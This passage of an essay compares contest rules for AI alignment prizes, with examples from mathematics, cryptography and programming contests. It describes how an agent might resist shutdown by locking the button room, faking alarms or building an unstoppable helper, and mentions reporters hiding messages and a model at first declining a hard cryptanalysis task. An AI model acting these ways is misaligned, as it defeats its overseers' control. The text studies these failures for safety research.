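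This calculation assumes independence, which is doubtful when the same few people look for counterexamples to every proposal, as Christiano and Xu largely did at ARC. They would have missed any type of failure that neither of them could imagine, however many hours they spent.

Suppose that 5 per cent of flaws are of a kind that nobody in the group can think of. Each breaker also misses about 5 per cent of the remaining flaws, independently of the others, so each still finds about 90 per cent overall. With the same 1 per cent starting probability, the chance that a survivor is sound becomes:

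| Breakers who find nothing | If all their misses are independent | If they share the blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 50% | 16% |
| 3 | 91% | 17% |
| Any larger number | Approaches 100% | Never above 17% |

Adding more breakers from the same group after the second achieves almost nothing. Someone with a different background could help much more, even if they were worse at finding ordinary flaws.

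The entries were not independent either, since many contained the same ideas. If all 200 unsound entries contained the same idea, a breaker with a 90 per cent chance of seeing the flaw would eliminate all of them nine times in ten and none otherwise. An average of 20 unsound entries would still survive, but any single contest would leave either 0 or 200. If all 200 survived, the organiser might take it as encouraging that so many people had reached the same unbroken idea.

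### What counterexamples do to the claim itself

Mathematicians have had blind spots like this. In *Proofs and Refutations (I)*, Lakatos (1963) tells the history of one theorem through an argument in an imaginary classroom. The theorem is about polyhedra, which are solids with flat faces, such as cubes and pyramids. According to the theorem, V − E + F = 2, where V, E and F are the numbers of corners, edges and faces. For a cube, 8 − 12 + 6 = 2.

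Leonhard Euler noticed the pattern in 1750 and checked it on prisms, pyramids and other solids. In 1811 Augustin-Louis Cauchy gave a proof, which begins by removing one face and stretching the rest flat like a sheet of rubber. Soon afterwards, Simon Lhuilier published a counterexample inspired by a friend's crystal collection, in which some crystals had others inside them. Johann Hessel added two more in 1832:

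| Solid | V | E | F | V − E + F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube | 8 | 12 | 6 | 2 |
| Cube with a smaller cube-shaped hollow inside | 16 | 24 | 12 | 4 |
| Two tetrahedra that share an edge | 6 | 11 | 8 | 3 |
| Two tetrahedra that share a corner | 7 | 12 | 8 | 3 |

The claim had survived for about 60 years, although anybody could have refuted it by counting the corners of a hollow box. Lakatos suggests that Cauchy could only imagine polyhedra that were, in effect, deformed spheres. Checking more solids of that kind would never have revealed the problem.

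Lakatos distinguishes counterexamples to a claim from counterexamples to a step in its proof. Cauchy's proof of Euler's formula divides the flattened surface of a polyhedron into triangles and removes them one by one. A pupil objects that removing a triangle from the middle doesn't work as the teacher described. The objection shows that the step fails, but the cube still satisfies the formula. ARC's reply to the compression proposals was closer to a counterexample to a step, because it undermined the builder's argument without showing that training would go wrong.

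Another pupil tries to save the theorem by denying that the hollow cube is a polyhedron. The pupil calls it a monster and redefines a polyhedron as a surface, which excludes the hollow cube but not the joined tetrahedra. A further definition excludes those too. A classmate then sarcastically suggests defining polyhedra as whatever satisfies the formula, so that nobody has to investigate further.

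A builder can protect an ELK strategy from counterexamples in the same way, by narrowing what counts as a possible situation or as something the predictor "knows". ARC itself narrowed the problem by setting aside counterexamples in which a model escapes its training set-up. Anyone who wanted to use a strategy that survived this narrower test would have to rule out such an escape by other means.

Changing the terms can also be progress. *Lakatos as Dialectical Realist* (2009) quotes a passage in which Lakatos describes what happens after a theorem is improved. Mathematicians look for the theorem's new central concept in other proofs, and the old counterexamples become examples in new fields of study. Something similar happened with hidden messages, which were a counterexample in the contest and then became the subject of Hoagy Cunningham's research grant.

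### How far can cryptographers trust an unbroken cipher?

Cryptography offers the best record of people trusting designs because attacks on them have failed. Cryptographers also commonly warn that it matters who did the attacking. In *Schneier's Law*, the cryptographer Bruce Schneier writes that anyone from a clueless amateur to the best in the field "can create an algorithm that he himself can't break". He says it is hard to create one that nobody else can break after years of analysis. Charles Babbage complained in 1864 that everybody who knew a little about deciphering believed they could invent an unbreakable cipher.

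A reader's comment below Schneier's post quotes Phil Zimmermann, who wrote the encryption program PGP. As a student, Zimmermann invented a scheme that seemed secure against any intelligence agency. Years later, he found the same scheme in several textbooks, where breaking it was a homework exercise.

Schneier therefore thinks that designers who believe in their own system should first be asked what they have broken. By that test, ARC's opinion of a strategy deserved far more weight than an ordinary entrant's, because its researchers had broken so many strategies. But Schneier's warning would also have applied to ARC if it had invented a strategy and failed to break it.

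Experienced attackers can miss things for years too. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs public competitions to choose encryption methods that will withstand quantum computers. In 2022 researchers completely broke one candidate, SIKE. The attack took an hour on a laptop, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026).

HAWK, a candidate scheme for signing digital documents, had survived two years and two rounds of expert review when Anthropic published an attack on it in July 2026. One researcher had worked on the attack with the company's AI model Claude Mythos Preview. The researcher had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert in this branch of cryptography. Finding, developing and checking the attack took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000 in computing fees. The attack halved HAWK's effective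 key strength, and the designers withdrew the scheme from the competition.

Léo Ducas, one of HAWK's designers, says it was not completely broken. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) reports that people can still use HAWK securely, but that it is then too inefficient to compete with other methods. ARC would have counted a similar loss of efficiency against an ELK strategy.

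Ducas also recalls that three or four earlier attacks had come very close, and one of the researchers behind that work thinks only a modest step was missing. A person reached similar results in the same week as the AI. So the two years of review had produced useful warnings, but anyone who checked only whether HAWK was still unbroken would have missed them. If an ELK strategy survives, the people who tried to break it should also publish their near misses.

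The search shows how easily an attack can fail for reasons that have little to do with the design. Of the two copies of the model that looked at the key idea, one rejected it as infeasible and the other found a way to make it work. If Anthropic had run only the first copy, the search might have ended as another failed attack on HAWK.

In a second project, Claude at first would not seriously try to break the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), a widely used cipher. It considered the task impossible because so many people had already studied AES. After a researcher told it to look for new ideas, it found a faster attack on a weakened version with seven rounds of scrambling instead of ten. When something has gone unbroken for a long time, that record can discourage further attempts to break it.

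Obscure proposals can go unrefuted because few people know about them. One participant in a forum discussion about builders and breakers had offered $1,000 on a profile page to anyone who could change their view, and nobody had tried. Another participant replied that they had not known about the offer.

Cryptographers can often test an attack by running it and seeing whether it recovers the key, as Anthropic did with HAWK. Anthropic could not do this with its attack on AES, and two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that the attack was correct. ELK researchers can never run a counterexample, because the predictor in it is imaginary, so it is harder for them to be sure that an attack on a proposal has succeeded or that it has failed.

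Cryptographers can also attack weakened versions of a cipher to see how much safety margin it has. Knowing that the best attack works on seven of ten rounds is more informative than knowing only that the full cipher is unbroken. ELK researchers could similarly remove some of the nine features and record how many the breaker needs. A strategy that fails only when all nine are present is more robust than one that fails with two.

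### Failures that nobody can state

Real attackers can use attacks that designers don't expect. In *Why Cryptography Is Harder Than It Looks*, Schneier mentions art thieves who cut through the walls of houses with a chain saw, so burglar alarms on the doors would not have stopped them. Attackers of computer systems sometimes invent new mathematics. A breaker in the ELK game, however, can use only failures that somebody can describe.

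Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, criticised ELK partly on these grounds. He expects an AI's abilities to eventually start extending far beyond its training, in what he calls a "sharp left turn". The new abilities might not come from the training process at all, just as most human technology comes from culture and not from changes in our genes. Developers could then no longer correct the system by training it a little more.

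Soares also argued that the system's concepts might quickly become unreadable to the reporter. He compared this to someone who scans the brains of mammals throughout their evolution and learns to decode the scans. The early scans would give no chance to correct how the animals think about reproduction, because their brains do not yet contain that concept. A reporter might likewise work well for years and stop working just when the AI became dangerous. A reporter that could still understand the AI's concepts at that point might have to be so capable that people could build it only after the turn.

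Christiano replied that researchers should find and try to make progress on the hardest concrete difficulties they can understand. He added that they should not become too pessimistic about an approach until they can see fairly precisely where it gets stuck. He asked Soares to describe what the AI would be computing after the turn, so that they could discuss why that computation would keep tracking the world while the reporter stopped.

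ARC had considered several ways an AI could gain abilities outside ordinary training, such as running its own internal search for good strategies or working out better ways to think. Christiano thought some of these were real problems but saw none that ruled out ARC's approach. ARC wanted to update the reporter after each small step of training, starting from one that was honest at the previous step. Christiano did not picture the reporter as a separate mind that has to decode a finished alien one.

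Another participant objected that this method would systematically produce strategies that ignore unknown dangers. The participant argued that if the hard part of alignment is describing the problem precisely, researchers who work only on the parts they can already describe will miss it. Christiano replied by imagining a cryptographer who wants to stop attackers from secretly relaying and altering messages, and a sceptic who says to forget about this attack because the real difficulty is that security is hard. Christiano thought the cryptographer was doing the useful work, and that anyone who sees a deeper pattern should be able to give an example of it.

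Christiano's answer is persuasive as advice on what to work on. A researcher can do very little with a danger that nobody can describe, and he pointed out that existing strategies failed for much more basic reasons. But Soares's objection is stronger as a warning about strategies that survive. Dangers that nobody can state are the shared blind spot in the table above, and adding more breakers of the same kind does not reduce it. Christiano and Soares can disagree about the size of that blind spot and still agree on every verdict as long as every strategy fails to some concrete counterexample, but once a strategy survives, the verdict depends on the size of the blind spot.

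Christiano suggested a way to probe for unknown dangers. Researchers can take a fact about reasoning that people discovered partly by luck, imagine a world where nobody had discovered it, and ask whether an alignment strategy would still work on an AI that used the fact. This resembles hiding known flaws from a new breaker, and it could show that a strategy does not depend on people understanding everything the AI does. But researchers can choose only from facts that people have found, and facts that nobody would ever find may be different.

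## Which other prizes could use this rule?

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wrote its rule for one problem, but the rule would also suit other prizes for methods that have to work in every case, such as a prize for designing an AI that lets people switch it off. The rule would work poorly for prizes for forecasts or essays, because a single counterexample rarely refutes them.

### What has to be in place

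The rule works only if everyone involved can recognise a failure. In the Eliciting Latent Knowledge prize, everyone can agree that something went wrong if the diamond is gone and the reporter says it is still there. If people disagree about what counts as a failure, they will argue about aims over every counterexample, and who gets paid will depend on the organiser's taste.

The organiser must also decide in advance which situations a breaker may describe. With no limits, a breaker could defeat any vault by describing a meteorite strike. If only "realistic" situations are allowed, entrants will dismiss any situation that defeats them as unrealistic. ARC's nine features mostly avoided both problems, although they left a lot open, as the question of free details shows.

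Breaking an entry must take much less work than building one. In the earlier example, if ARC spent 80 hours on each idea instead of eight, its total would rise from about 395 hours to about 3,060. But breaking an entry must not be trivial, because a test that every entry fails in five minutes doesn't help anyone choose between them.

A public list of past counterexamples lets entrants check their own work. Without one, people send in ideas that the organiser already knows how to break. The organiser then has to pay for those ideas or reject them for reasons the entrants could not have known.

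Entrants must also trust the judges' skill. A judge who is bad at finding counterexamples lets bad entries through, and a good researcher may not spend 20 hours on a proposal if the judges seem unlikely to understand it. Publishing the counterexamples helps, because sceptics can check them without trusting the judges.

Even when all this is in place, the organiser should use a proof or an experiment instead of the rule if either can show that a method works.

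### Prizes judged on merit

The AI Alignment Prize, which Paul Christiano funded, asked for good work on alignment in general and published no list of objections to overcome. LessWrong's *2017-2019 AI Alignment Prize* gives these figures:

| Round | Entries | Winners | Prize money |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 6 | $15,000 |
| 2 | 37 | 5 | $15,000 |
| 3 | 12 | 2 | $10,000 |
| 4 | 10 | 4 | $20,000 |

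The number of entries fell even though, between the first round and the last, the share of entries that won rose from about 15 to 40 per cent and the prize money per entry rose from $375 to $2,000. In *Announcement*, Mowshowitz and Slepnev closed the prize because participation kept falling. In the comments, one participant recalled being discouraged because the winning entries looked more polished than anything a newcomer could produce. Another thought the money mostly went to people who would have done the work anyway.

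One of the organisers wrote there that nobody would do good safety work "just for a chance at 5K dollars". ARC later offered a minimum prize of $5,000 and received 197 entries. Its rule may have helped, because newcomers could see the standard and check whether they had met it. But ARC also had more money to give away and a detailed report on a single problem, so we can't tell from this comparison how much the rule contributed.

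Judging on merit has the clear advantage that it can reward work that describes problems instead of proposing a method. In the last round, Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant shared a $7,500 first prize for *Embedded Agency*, a series of essays about the problems facing an agent that is part of the world it reasons about. The essays mostly describe those problems, so a breaker would have had little to find counterexamples to.

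The AI Alignment Awards, which closed to entries in 2023, had two contests on narrower subjects. One was about the shutdown problem and the other about goal misgeneralisation, in which an AI keeps its abilities in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. *Announcing AI Alignment Awards* offered up to $100,000 for exceptional work. The official rules first posted with it, which the organisers later replaced, gave 25 per cent of the marks for understanding the problem, 50 per cent for explaining how the proposal helped and 25 per cent for explaining its limitations.

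According to *Winners of AI Alignment Awards Research Contest*, seven of the 118 entries won final prizes of $5,000 to $16,000. John Wentworth, one of the judges, wrote that an $11,000 winner's proposal "isn't particularly promising" but showed an unusually strong grasp of one part of the problem. Like ARC, these judges rewarded understanding, but entrants could not tell beforehand how much understanding they needed to show to win.

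Commenters on the announcement also complained that the panel came from a small circle and had very few first-author papers at leading machine learning conferences. One expected established researchers to find the combination of large prizes and subjective criteria "pretty fishy". The organisers replied that nobody had yet defined the problems well enough for precise criteria. ARC's rule would have suited the part of the misgeneralisation contest that asked for prevention methods, but not the part that asked for new examples of misgeneralisation.

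### When a proof can settle it

*Prizes for matrix completion problems*, a very different contest that ARC ran in 2023, offered $5,000 for a solution to either of two mathematical questions. The first was about tables of numbers, such as correlations, with some entries missing. If A and B have a correlation of 0.9, and so do B and C, the missing correlation between A and C must lie between 0.62 and 1. ARC would pay for a fast way to tell whether the gaps in a very large table can be filled consistently, or for a proof that the task is too hard for any fast algorithm.

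The Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered a prize for solving two matrix completion problems. It expected a correct solution to be about as easy to check as a paper at a leading theory conference, and warned that it might apply a stricter standard after five wrong answers. Nobody solved either problem, but *Matrix completion prize results* lists three $500 awards for useful contributions. ARC concluded that the problems were hard, and guessed that an algorithm could exist if its running time were allowed to grow faster with the required precision than ARC had wanted. Angell (2024) presented solutions of this weaker kind in *Polynomial Precision Dependence Solutions to Alignment Research Center Matrix Completion Problems*.

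The ELK rule would have been a mistake here because ARC could ask for a proof. Under that rule, ARC would have paid for a wrong algorithm as long as nobody had published a case in which it fails. ARC's more recent contest, which LessWrong lists with a prize pool of at least $100,000, rewards better algorithms for estimating the behaviour of random neural networks. An organiser can check these estimates by running the networks many times.

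### When somebody else does the breaking

*Build It, Break It, Fix It* (Ruef, Hicks and colleagues, 2016) describes programming contests with separate prizes for builders and breakers. Three contests in 2015 drew 116 teams. Builders had about two weeks to write a program, such as a tamper-proof log for an art gallery's security system. Breakers then had about two weeks to find inputs that made it fail, and builders had about two more weeks to repair it.

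The organisers accepted a report of an ordinary bug only if the builder's program failed the test and a correct reference program passed it. The builder lost 25 points for an ordinary bug and 100 for a security failure. The breaker gained the points the builder lost, but teams that found the same bug split them.

In the spring contest, 68 teams submitted 24,796 reports, and the software automatically rejected 15,314 of them, so one full-time organiser and two part-time judges could run the whole event. Rejecting those reports by hand, at 15 minutes each, would have taken about 3,800 hours. ELK has no reference program that would let software reject submissions in this way.

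Ruef and colleagues also counted two bugs as the same if one repair, addressing a single flaw, fixed both. In the spring, 375 repairs dealt with 2,252 reports, an average of about six each. The judges usually needed only a minute or two to confirm a repair.

A version of the repair test could replace ARC's judgement about how pessimistic a new counterexample is. For example, rewarding the reporter for helping a second AI repairs the problem of random answers, but does not stop the reporter from hiding messages in its phrasing. The test treats these as different counterexamples, so entries that failed only because of hidden messages would have won prizes instead of honourable mentions. The test would have been more generous than ARC, but easier to predict. However, it depends on builders making repairs, and in the spring contest they dealt with less than a quarter of the accepted reports.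 Many teams repaired nothing, perhaps because they had no chance of winning.

*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a contest that looks even more like ARC's. Defenders would build a program that labels pictures as birds or bicycles and may decline to answer when unsure. Attackers could see all its code and send in any picture. They would break the program if it called a picture a bicycle when at least three human judges unanimously agreed that it clearly showed a bird, or the reverse.

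A new program had to withstand every attack picture already submitted, which is close to ARC's rule about listed counterexamples. It then had to remain unbroken for 90 days to win half the prize pool. The other half was for attackers. ARC's prize had no such waiting period. Christiano co-wrote the earlier proposal, so it may have influenced ARC's rule.

The main contest seems never to have run. Its organisers began with a warm-up in which programs faced three fixed types of attack. According to the project's code repository, also called *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, an entry from December 2019 scored 100 per cent against all three, and the organisers were preparing the full contest. The code was last changed in September 2020, according to Good First Issue's *unrestricted-adversarial-examples*. The proposal is useful as a design, but nobody knows whether any program would have lasted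 90 days.

### A rule for the shutdown problem

The shutdown problem fits ARC's rule better than most subjects. Elliott Thornley, who won $16,000 in the AI Alignment Awards, describes it as designing agents that shut down when someone presses a button, don't try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursue their goals competently. A prize could use this rule:

> An entry must explain how to design or train an agent with a shutdown button. The entry fails if a breaker can describe a possible situation in which the agent (1) keeps working after an authorised person presses the button, or has built a machine that does; (2) chooses an action that gives a worse result whether or not anyone presses the button, to change the chance of a press; or (3) does its task clearly worse than an ordinary agent when nothing it does affects the button. The breaker may assume that the agent understands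 the button, plans ahead and can build other machines. An entry wins $5,000 if no listed counterexample, or combination of them, defeats it.

The list could open with these three counterexamples:

1. **The locked door.** An agent earns 100 for finishing its task and nothing if it is shut down, and there is a 10 per cent chance that somebody will press the button. It expects to earn 90. By spending 2 to lock the door to the button room, it cuts the chance to 1 per cent and expects 97.
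2. **The false alarm.** The builder pays the agent 90 for being shut down, so that it won't mind. Then the task goes badly and is worth only 50. If the agent does nothing, it expects 54. By spending 2 on a false alarm that makes a press 99 per cent likely, it expects about 88.
3. **The helper.** The agent never touches the button, but it builds a second machine without one. When somebody presses the button, the agent stops and the helper finishes the task.

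A builder might set the reward for shutdown to exactly what the agent would otherwise have received. That could remove the agent's reason to lock the door or raise the alarm, but the builder would still have to explain why the agent wouldn't build a helper.

The organiser has to word the competence condition carefully. It might seem natural to demand that, of two actions with the same chance of a press, the agent always prefers the one with the better expected result. Maximilian Snyder, who won $11,000, proved that no agent can always meet this demand and also refuse to pay to influence the button, unless its preferences go round in a circle. These invented numbers show how:

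| Action | Chance of a press | Result if pressed | Result if not pressed | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| B | 90% | 1 | 11 | 2 |
| C | 10% | 0 | 10 | 9 |
| D | 10% | 11 | 1 | 2 |

The button is equally likely to be pressed under A and B, so the agent must prefer A to B, and for the same reason it must prefer C to D. But B gives a better result than C whether or not anyone presses the button, so the agent must prefer B to C. Likewise, it must prefer D to A. It therefore prefers A to B, B to C, C to D and D to A.

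The proposed rule tests competence only where the agent cannot affect the button. A breaker might still offer the agent a series of swaps that lead back to where it started, charging a small fee for each. The organiser should decide before the contest opens whether that counts as a failure, since it might defeat every entry.

The rule would have paid fewer of the four real winners on this subject. Thornley proposed agents with no preference between being shut down at different times, even if one time becomes slightly better. Such an agent has no reason to give anything up to delay shutdown, and Thornley argued that training could also make it build only helpers that people can shut down. This entry would have had a good chance. Elliot Nelson, who won $6,000, wanted the agent to value shutdown because people might correct its beliefs before restarting it. Nelson acknowledged that an agent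 already certain of its goal would lose most of that reason, so a breaker could raise the locked door again as a counterexample.

The organiser would need a separate prize for work that isn't a design for an agent, such as Snyder's theorem and the remaining winner, a paper on using language models to write tests for other language models. ARC similarly offered intermediate prizes for clarifying the problem.

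People also disagree about what failure is. Commenting on the copy of the results that Akash (2023) posted, Ryan Carey argued for a different target called "shutdown instructability". It requires the AI to obey an instruction to shut down but, unlike older definitions, does not simply forbid it from manipulating people. Under the rule above, an agent that talks its owner out of pressing the shutdown button has failed only if the effort made its results worse. Carey and Thornley might want to change that in different ways.

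### Forecasts, essays and plans

A single counterexample can't refute a probabilistic forecast, because the forecast already allows for cases in which it turns out wrong. *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, an entry for the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize, takes six assumptions that together imply human extinction and estimates how likely each one is. If the six were independent and equally likely, each would need a probability of about 84 per cent for the chance of all six holding to be 35 per cent. A critic could describe a world where the third assumption is false, but the estimate already gives such worlds a substantial probability. To damage the argument, the critic has to show that one of the probabilities is too high.

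An organiser can score forecasters over many predictions by checking whether events they call 70 per cent likely happen about 70 per cent of the time. This doesn't work for a single prediction about human extinction.

ARC's rule could also work poorly for essay contests about the future. In 2023, Open Philanthropy ran a contest for new considerations that could change its views on when transformative AI will arrive and how dangerous it will be. It received 135 entries, and *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft, 2023) lists prizes of $25,000, $37,500 and $50,000. An essay can contain a serious mistake and still raise a point that ought to change the reader's mind. ARC's rule could reject that essay for its mistake and reward a sound essay that gives the reader no reason to change their views.

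Counterexamples to governance plans are too easy to find. Every treaty fails if enough countries refuse to sign, and every licensing scheme fails if the inspectors take bribes. A worst-case test would reject all of them, but a government needs to know which plan fails least often and does the least harm when it fails. People also want different things from such a plan, so they will disagree about what counts as failure. If a licensing rule delays a useful medical system by a year, some will call that a failure, while others will accept the delay for the sake of safety.

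Parts of a plan could still use the rule. Suppose someone proposes a way to detect whether a company has secretly trained a large model. Everyone can recognise an undetected training run as a failure, and a breaker can look for ways to hide one.

### What an organiser could change

An organiser could pay outsiders, starting with the other entrants, to attack the entries. In the programming contests, teams that had also built a qualifying program found about five more security bugs than teams that had not, after adjusting for team size and contest. Good programmers may simply be good at both building programs and finding bugs, but that would still be a reason to ask entrants first.

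If ARC had spent half of its $250,000 prize budget on breakers, it could have afforded only 25 minimum prizes. Outside breakers could also collude with builders. Under ARC's rule, an entry wins if it fails in a new way, so a builder could plant an unusual flaw and let a friend collect the reward for finding it. Builders in the programming contests had no reason to do this, because they lost the points that the breaker gained. An organiser who copies ARC's rule would have to make the builder pay part of the breaker's reward, or withhold the reward when the flaw looks deliberate, which is hard to judge.

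A fixed attack period would suit a large prize better than a small one. ARC could have held back half of any $50,000 award for 90 days and paid it only if nobody broke the proposal. Entrants would have to wait for their money, and surviving 90 days means very little if nobody skilled tried to break the proposal. Brown and colleagues therefore planned to attach a small reward for attackers to the most promising programs. Teams could also put up the reward for an attack on their own program and get it back if the program survived. This would be a good sign of confidence, but only teams with money to spare could give it.

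If the organiser publishes a probability with each counterexample, the breaker should not choose it. A breaker whose reward depends on the probability will exaggerate it, and the builder will understate it. Several independent judges could each give an estimate, though this would take more of their time. Nobody could check the accuracy of those estimates later if the counterexample concerns systems that may never exist.

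Freezing the list for the whole contest would protect late entrants, but people might prepare for the list instead of the problem. Brown and colleagues showed this with a few-line defence that adds random noise to a picture and rounds the program's answer to yes or no. It completely stopped two of the three fixed attacks without making the program any better at recognising birds. A sensible compromise is to freeze the list during each round and update it before the next, although the organiser would then pay for some duplicate ideas within a round.

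### When AI does the work

AI has made research very cheap where a computer can score the results. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, a 2026 project in Anthropic's fellowship programme, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents look for ways to train small models out of ten bad habits, such as flattering users or stating things they know to be false. Each agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the human researchers who supplied ideas for comparison earned $150 an hour. On all seven problems for which people proposed ideas, the best AI method beat the best human one, after an average of 6.4 hours.

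The comparison favoured the AI, because the people could not test and revise their ideas, and the winning AI method was the best of roughly 150. To prevent cheating, Chen and colleagues kept one test for each problem hidden from the agents and used other AIs to check that the code did what the agents claimed. They chose these problems because public tests could measure success, and they name eliciting latent knowledge as an example of a task that is hard to supervise.

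Carlsmith makes a similar distinction in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, and is most optimistic about automating research that people can evaluate by experiment or formal methods. Carlsmith hopes this research will then help with the conceptual kind. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues warn that on tasks where human judgement is systematically flawed, AI agents could produce convincing safety assessments with undetected errors, even without trying to deceive anyone. Anthropic counts judging research proposals, as ARC's judges did, among the hard-to-verify parts of safety research.

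ARC's rule lies between the two kinds of work. A person can usually check a specific counterexample more easily than a general claim that a method is safe, and a valid counterexample is just as good if an AI found it. An organiser could therefore let AI agents attack every entry and ask people to check only the attacks that seem to succeed.

But people's checking time does not get cheaper as AI does. Suppose AI breakers produced ten claimed counterexamples to each of the 37 ideas in the earlier example, and each counterexample took a person an hour to check. Checking them all would take 370 hours, compared with 296 for finding the counterexamples by hand. The AI would save no time unless it could discard most of its own mistakes.

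Counterexamples are easier to check in the shutdown prize, because a breaker can often write the whole counterexample as a small table of actions, probabilities and results. If the entrant also states exactly how the agent chooses, a program can work out what the agent would do and reject false counterexamples in seconds. If the entry describes a training method instead, somebody has to judge whether training would produce an agent that chooses that way.
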